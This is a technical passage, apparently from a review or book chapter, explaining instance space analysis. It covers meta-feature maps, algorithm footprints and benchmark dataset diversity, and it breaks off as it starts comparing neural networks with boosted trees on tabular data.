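These values have very different scales. The number of rows can reach the thousands, while class entropy for two classes never exceeds 1. The software therefore limits extreme values of each meta-feature, applies a power transformation to make skewed values more symmetric, and rescales the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

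The coordinates Z are weighted sums of the meta-features:

Z = AF,

where A contains two weights for each meta-feature, one for each axis. The software chooses the weights, together with two further matrices B and C, to minimise

||F − BZ||² + ||Y − CZ||².

Here ||·||² is the sum of the squared entries. BZ is an estimate of the meta-features from the two coordinates alone, and CZ is an estimate of the algorithms' scores from the same coordinates. Both estimates are linear, so the total error is small if each meta-feature and each algorithm's score rises steadily in some direction across the map.

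Principal component analysis, the usual way to reduce data to fewer dimensions, minimises only the first term. It keeps as much of the variation in the meta-features as possible, whether or not that variation is related to performance.

Suppose a map has a single axis and covers three standardised meta-features and one algorithm. Two of the meta-features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but are unrelated to the algorithm's error. The third is unrelated to those two but completely determines the error. Principal component analysis puts the axis along the two correlated meta-features, because that captures 1.9 units of variance and the third captures only 1. The error then shows no trend along the axis. With the performance term included, an axis along the third meta-feature captures 1 unit of variance in the meta-features and 1 in performance. This total of 2 exceeds 1.9, so the axis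 follows the third meta-feature and the map shows the error perfectly.

A second algorithm with the same errors would raise the total to 3. Similar algorithms therefore count several times, and the shape of the map, like a mean rank, depends on which algorithms are in the portfolio. Three of the ten algorithms in the 2018 portfolio, for example, were versions of the support vector machine.

The best weights are also not unique, because rotating or stretching the map and adjusting B and C to compensate leaves the error unchanged. "Up" and "right" therefore have no inherent meaning. The software runs the optimisation 30 times from random starting points and keeps the map whose distances between datasets best match those before the projection.

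### Ten classifiers on 235 datasets

The 2018 study is a good example of such a map. It used 235 datasets, 210 of them from the UCI repository, long the standard source of test data for machine learning. The ten algorithms were naive Bayes, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis (LDA and QDA), the decision-tree programs CART and J48, nearest neighbours, three support vector machines, and random forests. All ran with their default settings.

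The custom projection's minimised error was 1,866. The ten meta-features and ten error rates, once standardised, have a total squared size of about 4,700 over 235 datasets, so the projection's two coordinates capture about 60% of the variation. Coordinates from principal component analysis left an error of 2,040, so they capture about 57%, only slightly less than the custom projection on these datasets.

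The researchers also used R² to measure how well a straight trend across the map fits each quantity. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means there is no such trend.

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| N1, the share of rows on the class boundary | 0.910 |
| Error of nearest neighbours | 0.805 |
| Median over all meta-features and algorithms | 0.650 |
| Error of QDA | 0.367 |
| Highest attribute entropy | 0.116 |

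N1 and nearest neighbours both fit well, as expected, since both depend on the classes of neighbouring rows. The map is a poor guide to where QDA works. QDA assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, and none of the ten meta-features measures this directly.

The number of rows increases towards the bottom of the map and the number of classes towards the left. Most algorithms do best at the bottom left, so datasets with many rows and many classes were relatively easy for most of them, though not for LDA and QDA. The result for classes is surprising, because more classes usually mean more ways to be wrong, and it may reflect some other property of the datasets with many classes in these repositories.

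The number of attributes shows no trend across the map, and the researchers concluded that it affects performance less than the number of rows or classes does. But they also found that which algorithm was best seemed to depend more on the number of attributes than on any other property. Both findings can be true because they drew the map from error rates, and such a map can easily miss a property that affects only which algorithm is best.

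Smith-Miles and Muñoz's software lets users define good performance relative to the best algorithm. If they do, it also replaces each score with its relative distance from the best score on that dataset before drawing the map. The map should then show more about how the algorithms differ and less about how difficult the datasets are.

### How to draw a footprint

A coloured map gives only a visual impression, so the method also outlines a footprint for each algorithm, the region where the evidence supports good performance. In the 2018 study, an algorithm's performance on a dataset was good if its error rate was at most 20%. The researchers built each footprint in four steps:

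1. Remove points that lie almost on top of each other, meaning closer than 1% of the largest distance on the map.
2. Connect the remaining good datasets into a mesh of triangles.
3. Delete every triangle with a side longer than 25% of the largest distance, because it probably spans a gap with no evidence.
4. Delete every triangle that contains too few datasets for its size, or in which less than 75% of the datasets are good.

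The remaining triangles form the footprint. If two algorithms' footprints lead to contradictory conclusions about the same region, for instance that each is the best there, a further step removes the overlap from one of them.

Three numbers describe a footprint. Its area is a share of the area that all the datasets cover. Its density is the number of datasets per unit of area, often given as a percentage of the average for the map. Its purity is the share of datasets inside it that are good.

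For example, suppose a map has an area of 10 and contains 100 datasets. An algorithm's footprint has an area of 4 and contains 50 datasets, of which 40 are good. Its area is then 40%, its density is 12.5 per unit or 125% of the average, and its purity is 80%. If the algorithm is good on 60 datasets in all, the other 20 lie outside the footprint. (Smith-Miles and Muñoz's text describes purity as the share of all good datasets that lie inside, which would be 40/60, or 67%, but their pseudocode calculates the 80%.)

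The area of an algorithm's footprint depends less on how many datasets of each kind were collected than the percentage of datasets on which it succeeds. Suppose 90 datasets crowd into the left half of a map and ten are spread over the right half, and an algorithm is good only on those ten. It succeeds on 10% of the datasets, but its footprint can cover up to half of the map. Adding more datasets like those on the left would lower the percentage without necessarily changing the area. The disadvantage of using area is that a handful of datasets in a sparse region can affect it as much as dozens elsewhere.

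Smith-Miles and Muñoz's current software finds dense clusters of datasets on which the algorithm does well and draws a tight outline around each cluster, instead of using triangles. It ignores isolated good datasets. It also sets no minimum purity, so a large footprint may contain many datasets on which the algorithm does badly.

### Which classifiers had the largest footprints?

In the 2018 study, J48 had the largest footprint, at 63.7% of the map, and QDA the smallest, at 8.5%. More than half of the map was easy, meaning that most of the algorithms had an error of at most 20% there, and about a fifth was hard.

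J48's lead is less secure than the figure suggests. J48 is the only algorithm with an error below 20% on an isolated dataset near one edge of the map. On the nearest other datasets, all ten algorithms have an error above 20%. The researchers said they would need more datasets there to tell whether J48 is really strong in that region.

They also drew footprints for the regions where each algorithm was the best of the ten. LDA, QDA and two of the support vector machines had none, because the datasets on which each was the best were scattered across the map. These four algorithms aren't necessarily bad. If ten algorithms have similar errors, luck largely determines which one comes first, and no algorithm is likely to be the best on three quarters of the datasets in any region.

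The researchers concluded that the datasets were too similar to reveal each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. They added that the algorithms might instead be essentially the same, at least with default settings, or that the meta-features might not distinguish the datasets well enough.

The 20% threshold probably contributed too. Suppose algorithms X and Y have these error rates on four datasets:

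| Dataset | Error of X | Error of Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 6% |
| Q | 12% | 18% |
| R | 24% | 30% |
| S | 41% | 40% |

Whether X and Y look alike depends on what counts as good:

| Definition of good | X is good on | Y is good on |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at most 20% | P, Q | P, Q |
| Error at most 5% above the lowest | P, Q, R, S | S |
| Lowest error | P, Q, R | S |

Under the first definition, X and Y have identical footprints, although Y makes three times as many errors as X on dataset P. A fixed threshold mostly separates easy datasets from hard ones. It is also easy to meet when one class is rare, because an algorithm that always predicts the common class counts as good.

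Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the definition of good performance "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledge that it strongly influences the results. But the threshold for good performance can't explain why four algorithms have no footprint for best performance, because which algorithm is best doesn't depend on it.

A support vector machine can do badly with its default settings and well after tuning, so its footprint under the defaults reflects those settings as well as the algorithm. The researchers acknowledged that tuning might change the footprints. *Extending Instance Space Analysis to Algorithm Configuration Spaces* (2024) suggests adding a second map, on which each point is a configuration of an algorithm, and studying the two maps together. This would show which settings suit which datasets, but it requires results for many configurations on every dataset.

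### A map of regression datasets

A later map uses a relative definition of good performance and far more datasets. Muñoz, Yan and colleagues, in *An Instance Space Analysis of Regression Problems*, published in 2021, ran 14 algorithms on 4,855 datasets with numerical targets. They measured the normalised absolute error,

Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ |yᵢ − ȳ|,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for row i and ȳ is the mean of the target. An error of 1 is no better than predicting the mean every time. An algorithm was good on a dataset if its error was within 5% of the lowest. With this definition, 59% of the datasets had exactly one good algorithm.

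Only 246 of the datasets came from public repositories. Another 4,310 consisted of points sampled from mathematical functions for testing optimisation software, and 299 came from time series. The map and its statistics therefore mostly describe artificial functions, which may differ from the tables people usually have.

Muñoz and colleagues chose seven meta-features and dropped six of the algorithms, mostly because they were rarely good. The projection gives each meta-feature these weights:

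| Meta-feature | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rows per attribute | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Mean correlation between attributes and target | −0.16 | 0.44 |
| Mean correlation between attributes | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| Mean mutual information between attributes | −0.41 | −0.10 |
| Error of a linear model | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| S1, how much the target differs between similar rows | 0.29 | −0.45 |

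If a dataset's number of rows is one standard deviation above the mean and it is otherwise average, it is at the upper right of the map, at (0.57, 0.53). If its linear error and S1 are each one standard deviation above the mean instead, it is at the lower right, at (0.61, −0.70).

Most algorithms had low errors at the upper right, where datasets have many rows and attributes that don't duplicate each other. Most had high errors at the lower left, where datasets have few rows and redundant attributes. At the upper left, the target is close to a linear function of the attributes and changes smoothly. Random forests and other tree-based methods did badly there, while linear models had mixed results. This fits the inductive bias of trees, which handle thresholds better than steady slopes. At the lower right, where the target is irregular and non-linear, most algorithms had mixed results.

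The two algorithms that stood out were gradient boosting, the usual form of boosted trees, and Bayesian ARD, a linear model that shrinks the weights of unhelpful attributes towards zero. The table compares them with two other methods that combine many trees.

| Algorithm | Datasets where good | Where it alone is good | Footprint area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 44.7% | 28.0% | 77.3% | 120.9% | 47.6% |
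| Bayesian ARD | 29.7% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 24.0% | 86.8% |
| Bagging | 23.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 108.0% | 83.3% |
| Random forest | 23.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 99.2% | 71.3% |

Gradient boosting's footprint is huge, but knowing that a dataset lies inside it barely helps a user predict whether the algorithm will do well. Multiplying the footprint's area by its density shows that it contains about 93% of the datasets. Gradient boosting is good on 47.6% of those, compared with 44.7% of all datasets.

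The footprint of Bayesian ARD is much more informative. It contains about 9% of the datasets, mostly on the left of the map, and the algorithm is good on 87% of those. But the footprint captures only about a quarter of all the datasets on which Bayesian ARD is good. The rest are mixed in with datasets that suit other algorithms, and the map can't separate them.

Muñoz and colleagues also trained a classifier for each algorithm to predict from the two coordinates whether the algorithm would be good. For gradient boosting, the predictions were right 66.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for always answering "not good". For Bayesian ARD, the figures were 76.5% and 70.3%. For the other six algorithms, the gain was at most 2.3 percentage points.

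They then combined these classifiers into a selector that recommends an algorithm for each dataset. Its choice was good on 56.2% of the datasets, compared with 44.7% for gradient boosting alone. Its mean error was 0.258, compared with 0.260 for gradient boosting and 0.118 for an oracle that always picks the best algorithm. Their table lists a lower mean error, 0.211, for AdaBoost, an older boosting method, which contradicts their statement that the selector's mean error was better than that of any single algorithm.

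AdaBoost was good on only 12.2% of the datasets but has a low mean error, probably because it rarely fails badly. The standard deviation of its error is 0.48, compared with 1.63 for gradient boosting and 2.49 for the selector, so a few very large errors probably raise the means of the other two. The selector is better for someone who wants a result close to the best possible, unless avoiding very large errors matters more to them, in which case AdaBoost is better.

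### What two dimensions leave out

Two coordinates can't preserve all the information in seven or ten meta-features, so very different datasets can end up in the same place. On the regression map, a dataset whose number of rows is one standard deviation above average is at (0.57, 0.53). A dataset with an average number of rows is at the same point if both measures of redundancy between its attributes are 0.86 standard deviations below average and its correlations with the target are 0.78 above. An algorithm that needs many rows might do well on the first dataset and badly on the second, and the map wouldn't show why.

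Simpson, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *ISA3*, extend the method to three dimensions, rotate the result to show the linear trends as clearly as possible, and introduce a new way of finding footprints that works in two or three dimensions. They tested it on methods of anomaly detection, which look for unusual rows without being told which rows are unusual. They also varied how the attributes were normalised, since *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Evaluation* explains that normalisation changes which rows are near neighbours. They found regions of strength for algorithms that had previously seemed weak.

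Adding a third dimension cannot increase the projection error, since any two-dimensional projection is still available. But it spreads the same datasets through a volume instead of an area, which leaves less evidence in each region. Some of the newly found strengths may also be due to the new footprint method rather than the extra dimension. Three dimensions are a reasonable improvement, but the projection can still hide relevant differences if they involve five or six meta-features.

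### One map for all the algorithms

Another objection is that a shared map can't suit every algorithm equally well. The projection minimises total error across the portfolio, so an algorithm that responds to unusual properties may fit poorly, as QDA did. Drawing a separate map for each algorithm would avoid this.

In *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach. They train a model to predict one algorithm's performance from each problem's meta-features, then apply SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual meta-features. For example, if the average predicted error is 20% and the prediction for one dataset is 32%, SHAP might attribute 9 of the extra 12 points to a high N1 and 3 to a small number of rows. These contributions replace the original meta-features, so two problems are similar if their meta-features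 contribute to the predictions in similar ways.

Nikolikj and colleagues sort the problems into four groups according to whether the algorithm does well and whether the model predicts its performance accurately. They offer explanations only for the problems with accurate predictions. This is sensible because the reasons behind a wrong prediction may also be wrong.

They tested the method on optimisers instead of learning algorithms. The problems were five variants of each of 24 mathematical functions, and in each of five rounds they held out one variant of every function. In every round, the optimiser they examined in detail did well on three functions and badly on six, and the predictions for these nine were accurate. It also did well on another five functions in every round, but the predictions for those were always inaccurate, so the method couldn't explain its success on them.

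The groups also depend on the prediction model. In the third round, the group with good performance and accurate predictions contained four functions with a random forest, eight with a nearest-neighbour model and two with a support vector machine. The optimiser's results were the same each time, so a user should check that an explanation holds for more than one model.

The main disadvantage of these maps is that they can't be used to compare algorithms. Each algorithm has its own coordinates, so comparing the sizes of their footprints or looking for overlap is meaningless. Nikolikj and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a way to understand a single algorithm. Choosing between algorithms still requires a shared map, even if it fits some of them badly.

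### Reading the map

Nikolikj and colleagues also point out that interpretation in instance space analysis is "human-driven". A researcher looks at the coloured maps, notices that an algorithm does badly where some meta-feature is high, and suggests a reason. With seven or ten meta-features to choose from, the researcher can easily find one that fits almost any pattern.

The footprint measures and the classifiers trained on the coordinates partly address this. Others can repeat these calculations, and the results can contradict a visual impression, as the purity of gradient boosting's footprint does. Other researchers can also download the data from MATILDA and redraw the maps. Muñoz and colleagues say that their findings depend on their choice of datasets, algorithms and definitions, and that firmer conclusions would need a more comprehensive study.

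Calculations can't show why a pattern occurs, however. On the regression map, trees do badly where the target is nearly linear, but datasets in that region also have attributes that correlate more strongly with the target. Separating these two possible causes would take an experiment like Herre and colleagues' test with added noise columns, and a map is best used to suggest such experiments.

### Maps of rows within one dataset

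An algorithm's score on a single dataset is itself an average over rows, and it can hide groups of rows on which the algorithm fails. *PyHard* (Paiva, Valeriano and colleagues, 2021) applies instance space analysis to this problem, using maps on which each point is a row of one classification dataset.

They run seven classifiers on the dataset and calculate the hardness of each row,

hardness = 1 − (1/m) Σ pⱼ,

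where m is the number of classifiers and pⱼ is the probability that classifier j gives to the row's true class. If three classifiers give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the hardness is 0.2. In place of meta-features, they use measures of why a row might be hard, such as the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to another class. They rotate the map so that hard rows are at the upper left and easy ones at the lower right.

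Paiva and colleagues drew such a map for the records of 5,156 people in the Brazilian city of São José dos Campos who had tested positive for COVID-19. Half of them were later hospitalized, and the task was to predict which ones, using their age, sex, symptoms and existing illnesses. Most records were easy to predict, but the map showed three clusters of hard ones.

One cluster contained people recorded as not hospitalised whose attributes resembled those of hospital patients. Paiva and colleagues checked the original records and found that some of these people had the wrong label, while others were atypical cases, such as people who sought hospital care too late. Another cluster contained people who went to hospital but had only a few mild symptoms recorded, possibly because their forms were incomplete.

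The hard rows appear together because the projection and the rotation are designed to group them. The clusters were useful because they pointed to mistakes in the data that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. A list of the hardest rows might have revealed many of the same mistakes, but the map also separates them into groups with different likely causes.

*Analyzing datasets under Instance Space Analysis framework*, a later work by Rodrigues, Barros and colleagues, adds a boundary around the region where rows could plausibly lie and recommends an algorithm for each row. The recommendations are of limited use for new patients because most of the hardness measures depend on the row's true class, which nobody knows until the patient goes to hospital or recovers at home.

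Rodrigues and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect footprints. They took a dataset of about 11,000 rows on eye movements during reading and changed the labels of 10%, 15% and 20% of the rows. The footprints of the seven classifiers generally shrank. They usually shrank more when certain classes were mistaken for certain others, as often happens in practice, than when the errors were completely random. Gradient boosting, however, was fairly robust to mix-ups between specific classes.

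The neural network had the smallest footprint of the seven classifiers on the eye-movement data, although a neural network of the same type had the largest on the COVID-19 records.

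## Do benchmark suites cover the possible datasets, and can gaps be filled?

A map of datasets can show how an algorithm performs only in regions where somebody has tested it. Researchers who mapped 235 classification datasets suspected that the datasets were too similar to reveal each algorithm's strengths. If so, researchers need more varied datasets, which they can look for in repositories or generate.

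### Easy and narrow suites

Doubts about the standard test datasets go back to the early 1990s. In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte tested rules that use a single attribute, such as predicting repayment for everyone above a certain income. Over 16 datasets, these rules were on average only 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, a leading decision-tree program. About half of that gap came from two datasets, including one on chess endgames where the difference exceeded 30 points. The gap on the other 14 averaged about 3 points, so most of the datasets showed little of what a more complicated algorithm could add.

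In *On Comparing Classifiers* (1997), Steven Salzberg warned that the UCI repository was a very limited sample of problems, many of them easy. He also pointed out that when many researchers test on the same datasets, some researchers will find significant differences by chance.

In *Analysing Symbolic Regression Benchmarks under a Meta-Learning Approach*, Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2018) found little variety among the benchmark datasets for symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that predicts a numerical target. They listed the datasets used in 26 conference papers from 2013 to 2017 and computed 11 meta-features for 63 of them. Most had one or two attributes and fewer than 2,000 rows. When they used principal component analysis to reduce the meta-features to two dimensions, nearly all the datasets lay in one small region. Fourteen of the 26 papers used datasets that a 2013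 article had advised against.

Part of this crowding may come from the scaling. Oliveira and colleagues rescaled every meta-feature to run from 0 to 1. If the smallest dataset has 20 rows and the largest 10,000, a dataset with 300 rows gets a value of 0.03, right next to the smallest. On a logarithmic scale it would get 0.44. But changing the scale can't make the datasets themselves more varied, and most of them have only one or two attributes.

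More recent criticism is about how researchers use the datasets. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025), Tschalzev and colleagues gave examples of prominent studies that took datasets from OpenML and then tuned models poorly, overlooked strong baselines or preprocessed the data inappropriately. Careful curation, like TabArena's, can prevent some of these problems. However, curators mostly judge datasets one at a time, and a suite of good datasets can still leave large regions of the space of possible datasets empty.

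### Datasets that look different but test the same thing

Variety in meta-features is useful only if it changes how algorithms perform. An algorithm performance space therefore leaves out the meta-features and describes each dataset by the algorithms' scores on it. With m algorithms, dataset x becomes the point

(y(a₁, x), y(a₂, x), …, y(aₘ, x)),

and the distance between two datasets x and x′ is

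d(x, x′) = √( Σⱼ (y(aⱼ, x) − y(aⱼ, x′))² ).

Suppose three datasets have these sizes and accuracies:

| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | Linear model | Boosted trees | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 500 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| V | 40,000 | 60 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| W | 600 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

To compare their sizes, take the base-10 logarithms of the numbers of rows and attributes and calculate the distance in the same way.

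| Pair | Distance in size | Distance in performance |
|---|---|---|
| U and V | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| U and W | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| V and W | 2.08 | 0.14 |

Each of the three algorithms has almost the same accuracy on U as on V, even though the two datasets look very different. U and W look nearly identical, but boosted trees are best on U and the linear model is best on W. A researcher who can test on only two datasets would choose U and V to vary the size, but would learn more about the algorithms from U and W.

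This distance also has the flaw that it can be large between datasets on which the gaps between the algorithms are the same. If every algorithm scored 0.20 lower on a fourth dataset than on U, those gaps would not change, but the fourth dataset's distance from U would be 0.35, more than twice that of W. Subtracting each dataset's mean score first would remove this effect, but the distance would then no longer reflect how hard each dataset is.

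Performance spaces have attracted the most interest in research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on users' past choices. *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection* (Schulz, 2025) describes a 2022 study that sorted 51 recommender datasets into five groups by characteristics such as size and density, then ran five algorithms on three datasets from each group. Two datasets of Amazon reviews, one on films and television and one on toys, were in different groups but had the same best and worst algorithms. A dataset of film ratings and one of musical instrument reviews were in the same group, but the algorithms ranked in opposite order on the two.

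*Informed Dataset Selection* (Abbas, Heep and Sperle, 2025) placed 96 recommender datasets in a performance space with nearly 30 algorithms. Many of the Amazon datasets formed a tight cluster, although they had appeared diverse when researchers compared their characteristics. Testing an algorithm on five Amazon datasets may therefore provide little more evidence than testing it on a single dataset. Of the 58 full papers at the field's main conference in 2024, 22 used Amazon datasets and only 8 explained why their datasets suited the experiment, according to a count cited in *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026).

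However, a performance space depends on the algorithms in its portfolio. Abbas and colleagues expect a new algorithm to behave similarly on datasets that are close together. This is plausible if the algorithm resembles those already in the portfolio, but less so if it has a different inductive bias, and new kinds of algorithm most need testing. Schulz interprets datasets on which every algorithm does badly as unsolved challenges, but a dataset of pure noise would fall in the same region of the space.

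Owie built a tool that selects a varied set of datasets from a performance space. In each of ten test configurations, its selections were more diverse than all 30 random selections, according to the measure the tool maximises. This shows that the software works as intended but, as Owie acknowledges, not that the selected datasets are better for research.

### Making a dataset to order

Selection can't help if no existing dataset has the required properties. The simplest way to make new datasets is to swap the target with a categorical attribute. For example, a table of loans that records each borrower's region can become a dataset for predicting the region. Carlos Soares used this method in 2009 to make 983 new datasets from 64 UCI datasets. But the new target may have very unbalanced classes or no relationship to the other columns, and nobody can choose where on the map the new dataset will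 be.

Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space*, start from the map instead. They extended a method from the study of 235 datasets, which could produce only numerical attributes. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as a point in an empty region of the map, and fix the number of rows, attributes and classes.
2. Generate a dataset from random settings.
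3. Compute its meta-features and their mean squared difference from the target.
4. Adjust the settings and try again, until the difference is below 0.001 or the search has used about 100,000 attempts.

The numerical attributes come from a Gaussian mixture, which draws each row from one of several bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σₖ φₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ),

where φₖ is the share of rows from cloud k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ describes its shape. Each category of a categorical attribute has its own probability. Muñoz and Smith-Miles use three times as many clouds as classes. With four numerical attributes and three classes, each of the nine clouds has up to 15 settings: four for its centre, ten for its shape and one for its share. The search therefore has up to 135 numbers to adjust. It uses the same random seed every time, so any change in the meta-features comes from the settings and not from chance.

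They first tried to imitate Iris, a well-known dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. In one trial they tried to match its ten meta-features, and in the others only its position on the two-dimensional map. The table shows the error rates of four of their ten algorithms, including linear and quadratic discriminant analysis (LDA and QDA). For the generated datasets, the rates are averages over ten runs.

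| Dataset | LDA | QDA | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Ten meta-features, numerical attributes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Map position, numerical attributes | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Map position, categorical attributes | 42.4% | 66.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Map position, both types | 17.9% | 66.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Matching all ten meta-features reproduced the behaviour of the algorithms fairly well. Matching only the map position worked less well, and it failed badly for LDA and QDA when some or all of the attributes were categorical. QDA did no better than random guessing (a 66.7% error with three equally common classes) on datasets that a random forest classified almost perfectly. This is probably because QDA has to invert a matrix describing how the attributes vary within each class, which is impossible if an attribute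 is constant within a class. The map was already known to fit QDA poorly, but the result shows that an algorithm can perform very differently on datasets that share a map position.

They also generated datasets to imitate a small heart disease dataset, with 43 rows and five classes, from a nearly empty region where all the algorithms did badly. The generated datasets were hard too, with an average error of 37.5%, which suggests that the region is difficult in general. But most algorithms made fewer errors on the generated datasets than on the original. Naive Bayes, for example, had an error of 27% to 31% on the generated datasets and 48.5% on the original.

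Generating datasets at new positions on the map was much harder. Muñoz and Smith-Miles spread targets across the whole map but kept the datasets the same size as Iris or the heart dataset. The mean squared difference from the target averaged 1.38 for the Iris size and 3.40 for the heart size, compared with less than 0.001 when they aimed at the original positions. They concluded that datasets of a given size may be confined to certain regions of the map, because some meta-features are correlated with the number of rows or classes. They recommend giving each new dataset the same size as the existing dataset nearest to its target.

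Their generator may have contributed to these boundaries. It assigns the rows to classes at random, with equal probabilities, before the search begins. This probably keeps the class entropy near its maximum, and class entropy has by far the largest weight on the map's vertical axis. A generator that could also vary the class sizes might produce datasets beyond these boundaries.

### Varied datasets for clustering

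A clustering algorithm divides rows into groups without seeing labels. Generated datasets are especially useful for testing these algorithms, because real datasets rarely come with a correct grouping. *HAWKS* (Shand, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that represents each dataset as a set of bell-shaped clusters. It keeps ten datasets at a time, combines and alters them over 100 generations, and favours those closest to the requested properties.

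The main property is the silhouette width, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For one row it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the row's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 5, s is 0.6. The generator aims for a chosen average over all rows, while also limiting how much the clusters overlap and, if required, making them elongated.

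Shand and colleagues generated 448 datasets from 64 combinations of settings. They ran four clustering algorithms, two of them in two versions, on these and on 728 datasets from five other collections. Theirs was the only collection in which every algorithm was the best on at least one dataset, and no algorithm was the sole winner on more than 26% of the datasets in it. In four of the other five collections, Gaussian mixture models alone won on at least half of the datasets.

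This is good evidence of greater variety, though the size of the collection helped. The two versions of single-linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of rows, together won on only about 12 of the 448 datasets, and a collection of 20 could easily miss such rare cases. Another 36% of the HAWKS datasets were ties, in which at least two algorithms found the correct grouping exactly. Many of the datasets were therefore too easy to show which of the best algorithms was better.

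### Aiming at the algorithms' results

A generator can also aim directly at algorithm performance. In a second mode, HAWKS maximises the difference

score of algorithm A − score of algorithm B,

so it searches for datasets that A handles well and B handles badly. The results are often easy to interpret. To make single-linkage lose to a Gaussian mixture model, the search moved clusters close enough together for a few rows to form a bridge between them. To make k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest cluster centre, lose to the same model, it stretched the clusters.

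The search can also produce datasets on which an algorithm loses more because of an unlucky starting position than because of a lasting weakness. To make the Gaussian mixture model lose, the search often placed one large cluster far from several small ones, which made an unlucky start more likely. When Shand and colleagues reran the model from a different start on the datasets where it had lost, its score rose by 0.13 on average, on a scale where 0 is a random grouping and 1 is a perfect one.

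Language models offer a newer way to generate datasets on which algorithms get chosen scores. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection*, from May 2026, divides a performance space into a grid of 49 cells. One axis is the R² of nearest neighbours and the other is the R² of linear regression, where R² is the share of the target's variation that a model explains on held-out rows. For each cell, a language model writes a short program that generates a dataset. If the scores fall outside the cell, the researchers report them to the language model and ask for a revision.

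Of the model's 1,729 attempts, 28% produced a dataset in the intended cell. The model produced the full ten datasets for 47 of the 49 cells and seven each for the other two. One of those two was for datasets on which a linear model is nearly perfect and nearest neighbours are nearly useless.

The researchers then used the generated datasets to help train a classifier that predicts which of five algorithms suit a dataset, based on 12 meta-features. They tested it only on real datasets. When trained on real datasets alone, the classifier was right about all five algorithms 17.5% of the time. Adding 400 generated datasets chosen at random from a pool of 730 raised this to 35.1%. Adding 400 chosen mainly from cases where the two scores were close raised it to 26.0%, so broad coverage helped more than extra datasets around the hardest choices.

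These gains are encouraging because the test datasets were real, but the task was narrow. Four of the five algorithms were versions of linear regression, and even with the extra data, a third of the individual yes-or-no predictions were wrong. More than half of the 42 real datasets also shared a source with another, often differing only in the target, so predictions for an entirely new dataset might be less accurate.

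The datasets that fill a grid can also lack variety. Most of the generated programs varied only how curved the target's relationship to the attributes was, which hurts linear regression, and how many irrelevant attributes there were, which hurts nearest neighbours. About half used a sine function, and the typical program had independent, bell-shaped attributes and no categorical ones. Coverage for two algorithms doesn't guarantee coverage for a third. For example, nearest neighbours can have the same low score because of irrelevant attributes or because the target is mostly noise. A decision tree might ignore the irrelevant attributes, but it couldn't predict the noise.

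### Is an empty region a gap?

Some regions of the map are empty because no dataset could have those characteristics. For example, an attribute's mutual information with the class cannot exceed the class entropy. If 5% of the loans in a table went bad, the class entropy is 0.29 bits, so a mean mutual information of 0.5 bits is impossible. Muñoz and Smith-Miles acknowledge that the exact limits of their map are unknown. Failing to find a dataset for a region doesn't prove that none can exist, because the search can get stuck or the generator may be unable to produce data with the required characteristics.

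Other regions may be possible but rarely occur in practice. Someone choosing a default algorithm for business data gains little from results on tables that no business would have, but artificial datasets can teach a lot about when an algorithm fails, just as engineers learn from loading a beam until it snaps.

Generated datasets may also be unrealistic in ways that the chosen meta-features don't measure. Real tables contain missing values, dates, near-duplicate columns and categories that appear only once, and how algorithms handle these can determine which performs best. Adding meta-features to the target would help, but it would make the search harder and could still leave out something important.

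Researchers have not agreed on which population of datasets a suite should represent. It could be the tables in public repositories, the prediction problems that companies face, or every mathematically possible table. If all possible labellings get equal weight, the no-free-lunch theorem applies and all algorithms perform equally well on average. Shand and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully assess how well a set of benchmark problems covers the problems people may encounter.

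Spreading datasets evenly across a map still requires this choice, because "evenly" depends on the scale. In a suite covering sizes from 100 to 100,000 rows, about half the datasets will have more than 50,000 rows if the sizes are evenly spaced, but only about a tenth will if the logarithms of the sizes are evenly spaced. Both suites cover the same range, but an algorithm that does well on large tables would have a much better average on the first.

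## When do neural networks beat boosted trees, and do meta-features explain it?

Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks or boosted trees predict better on tables. A neural network passes each row through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies that favoured boosted trees and four that favoured neural networks, all using different collections of datasets. One of the seven used only five datasets and another used 11, so the choice of datasets could easily have decided the result.

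### The 2023 comparison

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the question with many more datasets. They ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets from OpenML, each with between 32 and about a million rows. Three were boosted-tree programs, 11 were neural networks and five were simpler methods such as nearest neighbours. Each algorithm had up to ten hours per fold to try its default settings and 29 random ones.

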